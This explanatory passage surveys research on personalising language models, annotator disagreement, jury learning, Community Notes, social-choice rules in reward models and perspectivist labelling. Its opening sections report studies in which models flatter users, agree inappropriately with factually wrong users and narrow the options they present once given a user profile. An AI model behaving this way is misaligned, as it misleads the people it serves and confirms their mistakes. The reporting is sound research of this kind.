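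Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether training amplifies a small reward for agreement. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on scores from another language model, which judged replies by written criteria for values such as supportiveness. One set of criteria rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 10 training steps, models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately 0.34 points more often than models rewarded for the opposite, and after 1,000 steps the difference was 2.95 points. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce this effect, and with randomly chosen values the difference went in either direction. The experiment supports the first link of the loop, but the reward came from a model's judgements, not a person's labels.

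### A profile before the question

Personal information in the prompt had the largest effect in the study. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular synthetic user. They gave these messages to 14 models and varied the material placed before each one.

| Material before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
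| Profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The last two rows are controls, which show that neither extra text nor the mere presence of a profile explains the increase. But the researchers wrote each message with a particular user in mind, so the matching profile may have mattered because it was relevant to the message. Real profiles contain much that is irrelevant to a given question, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their design probably overstates the effect in ordinary use.

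Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models when they were given the matching profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some developers have evidently trained models that can use a profile with very little extra sycophancy.

Tests with real people also show large differences between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 students to measure how often models gave overly agreeable personal advice. A memory profile drawn from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Models' explanations of politics moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views correctly.

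### From profiles to trained models

These experiments put information about a user in a prompt rather than training a model on that user's labels, so the figure of 6.97 points doesn't estimate the effect of an annotator embedding or a per-user reward. It is most relevant to systems that read a person's past labels from the prompt, because those also place personal information before the question. But a list of comments that Dev found toxic is quite different from a paragraph about his life and opinions.

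In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four language models to the opinions of 13 demographic groups in the United States, rather than to individual users, by training them on each group's most common answers to survey questions. They then tested the models for sycophancy on factual questions and personal conflicts, with no profile in the prompt and no clues to the group. The trained models still behaved differently from the originals, so training on opinions had changed how they responded to unrelated questions.

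The changes varied by group and by measure, were not all towards more agreement, and often cancelled out in an average. Models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers matched the groups' opinions better, and showed smaller harmful shifts, than models trained to imitate the preferred answers alone. A model trained on Dev's choices could therefore become more sycophantic about matters he never judged, but it may not. Zhao and colleagues also used at least 13,500 pairs per group, far more than one user would supply.

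### Advisers and debating partners

Whether a personalised model agrees with its user also depends on the kind of conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) distinguishes a model's warmth towards the user from its acceptance of the user's beliefs. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models a synthetic persona and had another model compare their replies with ones written without the persona. A score of 50% means the persona made no difference.

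When users asked for advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8%. The models used the persona to offer a different diagnosis. In debates, where the model acts as a peer, the personalised reply was more open to the user's view in 72.6% of comparisons after the user had disagreed. Over ten rounds of argument, arguments built on the persona's experiences made a model switch sides significantly more often, but a persona alone did not. On factual questions, personalisation didn't systematically increase agreement with wrong answers.

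These results suggest that Dev's assistant could be kind about his job search and still question his plans. But the two roles involved different questions, so the topic may explain part of the contrast. Kelley and Riedl also assigned personas at random, and the Meta study found that unrelated profiles had little effect on inappropriate agreement, so a persona that matched the question might have made the advisers more agreeable.

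### Other costs of personalisation

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISK, a benchmark that measures sycophancy and two other problems with personalisation. These are irrelevant personalisation, such as bringing up a user's health in an answer to a maths question, and preference narrowing, in which a model leaves out options that would have been useful. The researchers tested 13 models with a user profile, with retrieved memories of past conversations, with both and with neither.

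The narrowing result is directly relevant to the second link of the loop. For each of 100 requests for advice, the researchers pooled the options that models suggested to 50 different personas and marked which would be useful to each persona. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options when it had no user profile and 34.2% when it had one. Users cannot choose options they never see, so their later choices would make the narrow selection look right.

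Sycophancy scores fell by 61.7% on average under personalisation (higher scores are better). The judge measured how far a reply had moved from a general answer towards the user's preferences. A harmless adaptation can also lower that score, so the figure isn't a rate of false agreement. Wang and colleagues accept that some of these changes may be welcome, for example in emotional support. They also reversed the preferences in users' profiles, and 94.8% of the replies in that test switched direction, so the stated preference was evidently driving those replies.

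Asking a model to consider first whether it needs the personal information only partly solved the problem. It nearly eliminated irrelevant remarks in some models, but GPT-5.4-mini's sycophancy score improved from 20.3 to 48.0, still far below the 99.5 it reached without personal information. Its share of useful options rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%.

### Five days of advice

People may respond to a personalised assistant less strongly than these tests suggest. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. One group used an assistant that had no information about them, another used one that had a summary of a survey they had completed, and a third used one that could draw on their earlier conversations.

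Participants felt closer to the assistant and found it more competent as the days passed, whether or not it was personalised. In a final task, the personalised groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones in an exploratory analysis. The trial gives no sign that personalisation quickly makes people accept obvious errors, but five days is a short time for a loop to develop, and the assistants didn't learn from labels.

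The number of personal disclosures grew faster in the memory group's messages, even though participants didn't report disclosing more, so people may give a personalised system more information than they realise.

### Privacy of a label history

Labels can reveal things that a user never stated. Group membership often predicts a single label poorly, but many labels together can predict group membership well. Suppose people in one political camp call a certain kind of comment toxic 60% of the time, and people in the other do so 40% of the time. Each label changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If Farah calls 14 of 20 such comments toxic, the eight net labels change the odds by 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1. (This treats her labels as independent, so the true figure would be lower.)

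Other kinds of ratings carry the same risk. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014) collected ratings of television shows from 1,218 people to study how such ratings can expose political convictions. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that seemingly innocuous survey answers predicted annotators' race and gender substantially better than chance.

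Leaving demographics out of a model doesn't remove the risk. Deng and colleagues say their embeddings protect privacy because the embeddings need only a record of who gave which label, but they also observed that clusters of annotation embeddings differed in their common demographic features. Fleisig and colleagues raise a separate concern that IDs link people to their ratings on sensitive subjects, so they prefer survey questions. However, their data showed that a detailed set of survey answers can be almost as unique as an ID.

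Removing names may not be enough either. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) cites research by de Montjoye and colleagues, who used three months of credit card records to show how easily people can be identified in a dataset without names. Twenty yes-or-no labels have more than a million possible patterns, so a label history could also identify someone. An attacker would still need to know some of that person's judgements from another source, such as public likes.

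*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) suggests that combining predictions from many annotators could improve privacy. A personal filter cannot do this, because it has to output Farah's own prediction. Her data is easier to delete if her labels are only in a prompt, because removing them removes their influence. If they helped train a shared model, deleting her embedding leaves in place whatever the shared parameters learned from her.

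### Who sets the bounds

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules for personalisation, and a lower tier cannot override a higher one. The law comes first and rules out content such as incitement to genocide for every user. Within the law, each provider sets its own limits. Users decide the rest, such as how complex the replies are or how much the model remembers. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier version of the proposal, acknowledged that such rules would be difficult to implement and enforce.

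The middle tier is the most contestable. Kirk and colleagues call the choice of bounds subjective and contentious, and say that a provider may base its limits on profit as well as ethics. One provider might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions, which is also a political choice. Provider bounds also give developers back some of their power over what models say, although part of the case for personalisation was that a few developers and crowdworkers had too much of it.

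Sycophancy would mostly fall in this middle tier. Confirming Dev's mistake about the salary is legal and harms mainly him, so the provider decides whether the model should follow his preference for agreement. A rule against endorsing claims that the evidence refutes is easier to defend than a rule about political positions, because Dev can check the evidence himself. But somebody has to decide which claims the evidence refutes and which are only contested, and users will dispute that decision most on divisive subjects.

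Competition limits a provider's power, because users who find its bounds too strict can go elsewhere. It also gives providers a reason to loosen those bounds, since users who leave because the assistant corrected them may choose one that agrees with them.

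## Combining individual predictions into one decision

A personal filter can hide a comment from Ana and still show it to Dev, but if the forum deletes the comment, it disappears for everyone. A correction printed under a news post also has to be the same for all readers. For decisions like these, somebody still has to choose a rule that turns the predictions of each person's label into one verdict.

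Most classifiers already combine individual judgements by majority vote among whoever happened to label the training data. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers instead state whose judgements count, and in what proportion.

### A jury of predicted annotators

Their network combines three kinds of input. BERTweet, a BERT-style encoder trained on tweets, turns the comment into a vector. One learned embedding represents the annotator, and others represent the annotator's groups, defined by attributes such as race, gender and political affiliation. The group embeddings are learned from the ratings of everyone in a group, which helps with annotators who labelled few comments. The annotator embedding captures how a person differs from those groups.

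The network joins these vectors end to end and passes them through layers taken from recommender systems. Some layers multiply the inputs together, so the effect of an annotator's embedding can depend on the comment. The network then predicts the toxicity rating, from 0 to 4, that this annotator would give. Gordon and colleagues trained the network on the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected.

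Suppose a forum for women's football has to decide whether to remove a comment that mocks a referee. The developer gives six of the jury's twelve seats to women and six to men. The system predicts every annotator's rating, then fills the seats by drawing annotators at random from each group. In one draw, the women's predicted ratings add up to 8.4 and the men's to 2.4, so the jury's mean is 10.8 / 12 = 0.9. Gordon and colleagues count a comment as toxic if its rating is 1 ("slightly toxic") or higher, so this jury would leave the comment up.

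A different jury of six women and six men might have decided differently, so the system repeats the draw, 100 times in the published tests, and takes the median of the juries' means. If five draws gave means of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6, the median would be 0.9 and the comment would stay. The average is 1.02, so averaging would have let one unusual jury remove the comment. The developer also learns that two of the five juries would have removed it, which suggests a close case.

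The system can also search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. Let pₖ be the number of seats that group k has now, qₖ the number after the change, and sₖ the group's predicted rating. To turn "leave up" into "remove", the search minimises

Σ (pₖ − qₖ)², subject to Σ qₖ = 12 and Σ qₖsₖ / 12 > 1

If women's predicted rating is 1.4 and men's is 0.4, seven women and five men give a mean of 0.98, still below the threshold of 1. Eight women and four men give 1.07, so at least two seats must move to change the verdict. If both groups' ratings were below 1, no division of the seats would change it.

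Who fills a seat can also depend on the comment. In one of the paper's examples, six seats stay the same for every post, and the other six go to women if the post contains the hashtag #metoo and to Black jurors if it contains #blm.

### Accuracy and the moderators' choices

Gordon and colleagues tested the network on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments that were not in the training data. A classifier without information about annotators was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding only the annotators' groups lowered the error to 0.81, and adding their identities as well lowered it to 0.61, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from knowing the individual. This matters for the design because developers fill jury seats by group, and a juror's groups are a fairly weak predictor of how that juror will vote.

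The ordinary classifier was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. With the full network, these errors fell to 0.65 and 0.62, which narrowed the gap from 0.29 to 0.03.

To test predictions for whole juries, the researchers used 550 sets of ten people who had rated the same comment. The mean of the ten predictions differed from the mean of the ten actual ratings by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. If the errors for the ten people were independent, averaging would have cut the individual error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The network must therefore sometimes predict too high or too low for many jurors at once, and drawing more juries cannot correct that.

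*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a model that predicts ratings at least as well as jury learning on every dataset tested and trains about twice as fast. A developer could replace jury learning's original network with this model and keep the rest of the procedure.

Eighteen moderators of online communities, mostly on the chat platform Discord, designed juries for a hypothetical social network. In the original data, white annotators did 74% of the labelling. The 16 juries that the researchers analysed had 2.9 times that data's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Thirteen moderators said they aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten said they favoured groups that the sample comments targeted.

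On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose decisions were reversed, compared with 37% on the rest. However, the juries also used a more accurate model than the classifier, so some decisions might have changed with any jury. Running the same network with a jury that matched the original annotators would have separated the effect of the moderators' choices from the effect of the model.

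### Majority, mean and the worst-off person

Jury learning takes a majority vote when jurors answer yes or no and a mean when they give ratings, and the two methods can lead to different decisions for the same group of people. The tweet mocking somebody for making memes all day received ratings of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a forum removes anything rated at least 2, "moderately toxic". A majority vote removes the tweet because three of the five people rated it 2 or higher, but averaging the ratings keeps it because the mean is 1.8.

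The mean takes account of how strongly people feel, which a vote does not. It also reflects how people use the scale, so someone who always chooses 0 or 4 has more influence than someone who stays near the middle.

Neither majority voting nor minimising the total loss gives special weight to the person who loses most. Suppose a comment insults Ana, one of five people, by name. Leaving it up lowers only Ana's welfare, by 4 units, while removing it lowers the welfare of each of the other four by 1.5. Majority voting would leave the comment up, and so would minimising the total loss, since 4 is less than 6. A rule that protects the person who loses most would remove it, because the largest individual loss is 4 if the comment stays up and 1.5 if it is removed.

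This rule suits insults aimed at a few people, but it is hard to apply to predicted labels. A toxicity rating doesn't measure what somebody would lose if the comment were removed. The verdict also depends on one extreme prediction, and predictions for individuals are much less accurate than predictions for a jury. If people can report their own losses, anyone who exaggerates can determine the decision for everybody.

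### Agreement across opposed groups

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta's Community Notes similarly requires people who disagreed about earlier notes to agree that a new note is helpful.

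The system learns who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original model, which predicts rater u's rating of note n as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. μ is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency. fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product raises the prediction when both have the same sign. iₙ measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for viewpoint. Community Notes publishes a note only if its iₙ is at least 0.40. In effect, fᵤ is a one-number annotator embedding. A personalised system would use fᵤfₙ to decide what to show each reader, whereas Community Notes uses it to discount support that comes from one side.

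In a simple example, two groups of raters have viewpoints +1 and −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.4 for every rater. If both groups rate a note 1, setting iₙ to 0.6 and fₙ to 0 reproduces their ratings exactly. If only the +1 group has rated it, any values with iₙ + fₙ = 0.6 fit. Training penalises the squares of both numbers, with a weight of 0.15 on iₙ and 0.03 on fₙ, so the penalty is smallest at iₙ = 0.1 and fₙ = 0.5. The note stays hidden, and further approval from the same group won't change that. The model also predicts that the other group would reject the note, with a rating of 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0, even though nobody in that group has rated it.

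In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by an earlier rule, which published those that at least 84% of raters found helpful. The researchers used the same survey to choose among algorithms, so the 41% figure may be too high. A later survey found a 26% reduction, using notes selected with a lower threshold than the one for publication.

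Requiring broad agreement keeps most notes from being published. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta publishes 6%. The penalty on iₙ is equivalent to starting every note with about nine neutral ratings that count as zero helpfulness, so a note that raters score 0.6 higher than their leniency and viewpoint would predict still needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes already published. In a replay of X's data, this rule added 35,945 notes, which raters judged about as good as the notes that only X's rule published.

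Representing viewpoint with a single number also limits which disagreements the system can detect. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension, largely separate from left and right, that they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that caused little disagreement on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a one-number model treats two raters with the same politics as alike even if they hold opposite views of public health agencies, so it gives their agreement little weight.

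Applying this rule to toxic comments would raise another problem, because its effect depends on the default when people disagree. A disputed note stays hidden, but if a forum removed only the comments that both sides wanted removed, a disputed insult to immigrants would stay up whenever people like Hugo, who doesn't mind such insults, formed one side. A conditional jury could instead give the people whom the comment insults enough seats to remove it.

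### The voting rule inside a reward model

A reward model trained on everybody's choices also combines them, even if its developers never picked a rule for doing so. Researchers can identify the rule using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and explains why ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda scores. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

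Suppose the assistant can answer the question about a job offer with a list of considerations, a clear recommendation, or a mixture of the two. Ana, Ben and Carla rank the list first, the mixture second and the recommendation last. Dev and Eli rank the mixture first, the recommendation second and the list last.

| Reply | Preferred to the list | Preferred to the mixture | Preferred to the recommendation | Borda score |
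|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Mixture | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Recommendation | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Training adjusts the rewards until, for each reply y, the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the alternatives z equals y's Borda score. That average rises with r(y), so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. The mixture therefore gets the highest reward, even though a majority prefers the list to either alternative. Borda scores favour replies that few people dislike, so the winning reply may be a sensible compromise or a bland answer.

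Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority answer. Training then ranks replies by how many comparisons they win, a method called the Copeland rule. The list wins both of its comparisons, so reducing the data to majority answers changes the winner from the mixture to the list.

Near-copies of a reply can also change the winner. If the assistant writes four versions of the mixture and people are indifferent between them, each version has a Borda score of (0.4 + 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.58. The list still has 0.6, so it now wins, although nobody's opinion has changed. This could easily happen because language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many similar alternatives, but a developer must still decide how to measure similarity.

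These results assume that each reply's reward can be set independently, but a real reward model calculates all its rewards from shared parameters. In a linear model, training can give one reply a lower reward than another even when every annotator prefers it.

Sometimes the majority has no consistent ranking. Suppose Ana ranks three replies A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, because giving each reply a single score puts the replies in order. A maximal lottery avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily by picking a reply at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery's pick would get more votes on average in a head-to-head comparison. Here each reply gets a one-third chance. Cycles need at least three options, so they cannot affect a choice between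 removing a comment and leaving it up, but they could arise if the forum can also hide the comment behind a warning.

### What a second comparison reveals

Halpern and colleagues also compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with a reply worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The total benefit is the same. The first reply scores higher under Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits (for two people, 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3), and under the worst-off rule.

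If each person compares the replies once, half will choose each. The same split would appear if everybody were indifferent and chose at random, so the developer cannot tell the two situations apart from one comparison per person. Asking each person again would help, because people who choose at random, like Greta, often contradict themselves.

Under certain assumptions about how tastes relate to the features of a reply, two different comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of tastes in the population. A developer could then train a model to maximise total benefit, Nash welfare or the benefit to the worst-off. This works only if the dataset records which answers came from the same person, so such records can be useful even when the final decision is the same for everybody.

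### Juries of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) applies the idea of a jury to an assistant's replies. The method first learns factorised rewards, with shared bases and weights for each person. For each question, the assistant writes several candidate replies, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As society's values change, new people answer a small set of comparisons. The method fits their weights without changing the bases and adds these people to the pool of jurors.

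Freedman tested this on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who gave different weights to six moral concerns, including equality, authority and purity. Models fitted to 20 comparisons per person correctly ordered 86% to 91% of pairs of new replies. Each jury had 30 members and voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed on the reply in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, they agreed on only one question of three. On gender equality and marriage, the reply depended on the voting rule. Plurality voting, which counts first choices, most often picked the reply that the sixteenth-century juries had chosen. So did instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the reply with the fewest first choices. Borda and Copeland most often picked the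 reply that the twentieth-century juries had chosen. Freedman favours instant-runoff voting because adding near-copies of a reply doesn't change the result.

Freedman set the simulated people's weights by hand, so the test shows that the voting rule can matter but not how often it would. Real juries might also be less varied. In the preference data that Eldagla and colleagues studied, a user's own reward predicted their choices no better than the reward of another user picked at random. With personal models like those, changing the jurors would do little to represent different tastes.

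The proposal includes an upper bound on the error caused by outdated opinions in a jury. If people's values move by at most δ between recruitment rounds and the jury keeps everyone from the last ω rounds, old opinions add at most (ω − 1)δ / 2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's, or 2δ for five rounds. A shorter window reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors, which increases sampling error. The bound covers only values that the original bases can express, so fitting weights for new jurors may not capture disagreement about something new.

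### Who may choose the jury

A developer who can find the smallest change that flips a verdict can also find a jury that gives the verdict they want. Gordon and colleagues accept that selecting racist jurors will produce a racist classifier. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let the public try alternatives. They compare the discussions this would allow to an American court procedure in which the parties can object to the removal of particular jurors.

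Publishing the composition may not be enough. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that, at the earlier stage of collecting labels, the choice of who judges which item can also affect the result. Suppose one annotator is strict about health advice and another about politics. If each judges the subject they are strict about, the labels come out harsher than if they swap, although both answer honestly and do the same amount of work. Liu and colleagues used people's past ratings of chatbot conversations to make such assignments, while keeping the number of men and women who judged each item the same. In one split of the data, a model trained on the resulting labels flagged 72% of new items as unsafe, compared with 16% under ordinary assignments, which ignored past ratings. In another split, the figures were 5% and 0%. In a larger dataset, even the direction of the effect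 depended on which ordinary assignments they used for comparison.

Their model had no information about who gave each label. An annotator-conditioned model should be harder to steer in this way, because it can attribute harsh labels to a strict person. But a conditional jury can be steered when the decision is made, since it determines who judges which subject. Giving women more seats for comments about women is easy to justify, but the same feature would let a platform seat lenient jurors whenever a comment concerned an advertiser's critics, while the totals for the year still looked balanced.

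One safeguard is to fix the seats, including any rules about subjects, before anybody sees the verdicts they produce. Liu and colleagues tested a related measure on ratings of hazards in road videos. They fixed some of the assignments in advance, using a rule that ignored people's judgements. This narrowed the gap between models steered towards higher ratings and those steered towards lower ones, without reducing participation.

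Someone must still decide how to allocate the jury's seats. Gordon and colleagues imagine the founder of a social network inviting its members to try different juries and agree on one. Members have a better claim than the founder to decide whose judgement governs their discussions, but they may disagree about the seats as they do about comments, and would then need a voting rule. Freedman warns that a jury chosen without enough openness or public input could look democratic while producing unrepresentative results.

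The jurors have little say in the verdict. They were paid to rate some comments, and a model now predicts their votes on comments they have never read. Unlike real jurors, they cannot discuss the case or change their minds after hearing each other. A forum could reduce this problem by asking actual members to decide whenever moving one or two seats would change the verdict. For the remaining cases, Gordon and colleagues hold the organisation that runs the classifier responsible, regardless of who filled the seats.

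## Which label counts as correct

A jury's verdict determines what happens to a comment, but checking whether the verdict was right requires a standard, as does testing a model. Some of the tests described so far used the majority label as the standard, and others used each person's own label. A model can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

A fact or a published rule might determine the correct label, regardless of what annotators think. Otherwise, the correct label could be the majority's label, the full distribution of labels, or a separate label for each person.

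### Labels fixed by a fact or a rule

Whether a salary is above the going rate depends on what other employers pay. Annotators' answers are evidence about that, but the correct label stays the same even if most of them get it wrong. A rule can determine the correct label when no fact does. For example, a forum that bans threats needs a model that applies the ban consistently, regardless of how members feel about a particular threat.

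*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators set their own opinions aside and apply written guidelines. In descriptive annotation, they give their own opinions, so the labels work like a detailed survey. A platform that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, but a model personalised to a user such as Dev needs descriptive ones, because good guidelines remove most of what is particular to him from his labels.

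To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and all three labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
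| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given the short definition disagreed with each other as much as those asked for their personal opinions, and on much the same tweets. People evidently still answer with their opinions when a question sounds official. Many datasets don't specify whether annotators should give their opinions or apply a rule, so the labels are neither a clear record of opinions nor a consistent application of one rule. Unclear instructions also lead some annotators, like Eli, to think the question is only about cruel insults.

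High agreement shows that annotators can apply a rule, but not that the rule is good. If the guidelines classed every slur as hateful, annotators would agree on labelling tweets hateful even when members of a group were using the slur among themselves. The best argument for a written rule is that people can read it and object to it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline led to each label, which prescriptive annotation usually leaves out. But somebody has to write the guidelines, and annotators still use their own judgement in cases the guidelines don't cover.

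The wording of the question also affects the labels people give. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the dress code than that it matched the description. A model trained on the factual answers would therefore enforce the dress code more harshly than people would.

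### The majority as an estimate and as a vote

The majority label can be defended as an estimate of a hidden truth only if annotators are right more often than not. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, warn that some items are so complex that most raters get them wrong and only a minority are real experts.

They also point out that specialists can agree very little, with a kappa of only 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that a question is a matter of taste. One remedy they list is to ask at least 12 raters and keep an item only if its majority is statistically significant. With 12 raters, at least ten must agree to reach the usual 5% level. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it discards the disputed items, so nobody learns how a model handles them.

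The other defence is that the majority label is a fair vote. This works best when a decision binds everybody and affects them about equally. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from democratic labelling, which suits questions about a community's norms, to expert-driven labelling, which suits medical questions. They count lived experience as a form of expertise. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but if that annotator belongs to the group a comment is about and knows what a phrase implies, the average label may reflect prejudice.

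### Weak and strong perspectivism

Perspectivists collect individual labels but differ in how they use them. Basile and colleagues call an approach weak if it gathers many labels and then combines them into one, and strong if it keeps them separate through training or testing. Frenda and colleagues call work weakly perspectivist if it only collects and analyses individual labels.

Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, defines the distinction more philosophically. In this account, weak perspectivism assumes that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it than others. Strong perspectivism holds that several valid answers coexist and that correctness is relative to a group. Sirotkina recommends the weak form for factual tasks, where the strong form may treat noise as a perspective, and the strong form for evaluative tasks such as sentiment and toxicity,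 where the weak form hides legitimate disagreement.

A developer can keep everyone's labels without believing that everyone is right. A model that predicts Dev's labels is correct when it predicts what Dev would say, even if Dev is wrong about the comment. The correct prediction can therefore differ from person to person, even when the question they are answering has only one correct answer. To justify a personal filter, the developer needs a reason to act on Dev's opinion in this particular case, but doesn't need a theory on which all opinions are valid.

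Letting each group have its own correct label gives Dev less than he wants. Sirotkina's own classifier learned from about 82,000 ratings by 5,575 US adults to predict how political and social groups will react to an image. That suits a study of political audiences, but if the group's reaction counts as correct, a member who reacts differently still counts as wrong.

The best argument for a personal label is that for some questions only the user's own answer is relevant. *Whose Values?* (2025) takes this view of the values that people see expressed in social media posts, for which it finds no label that everyone accepts. A distribution of people's labels is more useful to someone deciding for many people, because it indicates how disputed the decision will be and surveys can check it.

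### A salary, a joke and a threat

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer "yes" to each of the three questions below, and Dev and Eli answer "no". Salary data show that the claim about pay is false, and the forum's rules ban threats.

| What counts as correct | Is the salary above the going rate? | Is the joke funny? | Is a threat against a referee acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact or a rule | No | Neither settles it | No |
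| The majority's label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The distribution | 60% yes | 60% yes | 60% yes |
| Each person's label | Yes for Ana, no for Dev | Yes for Ana, no for Dev | Yes for Ana, no for Dev |

For the salary, only the data give the right answer. The 60% figure accurately reflects what people believe. An assistant could use its prediction that Ana believes the claim to decide how much to explain, but if it treated her label as the truth, it would confirm her mistake.

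Whether a joke is funny is the clearest case for personal labels, at least when each reader can see different jokes, because one reader loses nothing when another laughs. A rule could ban a joke but couldn't change how funny readers find it. An editor choosing one joke for a newsletter needs the majority label or the distribution of labels, because every reader will get the same joke.

The threat endangers the referee, not the people answering. The referee may not use the forum and may have no label in any dataset. A personal filter could hide the threat from Dev and show it to Ana without making the referee any safer. A rule is the best standard here, although someone must still judge whether a comment is a threat or a joke. In that judgement, the referee's reading deserves more weight than Ana's. Moderators could at least learn from the 60% that many members don't take the comment seriously.

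Fleisig and colleagues argue that most labelling projects never state how much disagreement they will accept. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labelled a "painting" or a "bird" but not a "cat", and such limits are much harder to set for hate speech. Unstated limits are also hard to contest. They conclude that personalisation changes this problem but doesn't necessarily solve it, since developers must now decide when personalising is appropriate. One answer is for the law and providers to set bounds, but that leaves open where the bounds should lie.

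### Personalisation and the three forms of pluralism

An assistant's replies can reflect differing values in several ways. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model takes a perspective *a* along with the question *x*, and its reply faithfully reflects that perspective.
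- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

If 60% of people would advise Dev to accept a job and 40% would advise him to stay where he is, an Overton-pluralistic assistant presents both views. A distributionally pluralistic one advises him to accept in 60% of its replies and to stay in the rest, which is more useful for simulating a survey than for making a decision. A steerable one can give the advice that follows from Dev's own priorities.

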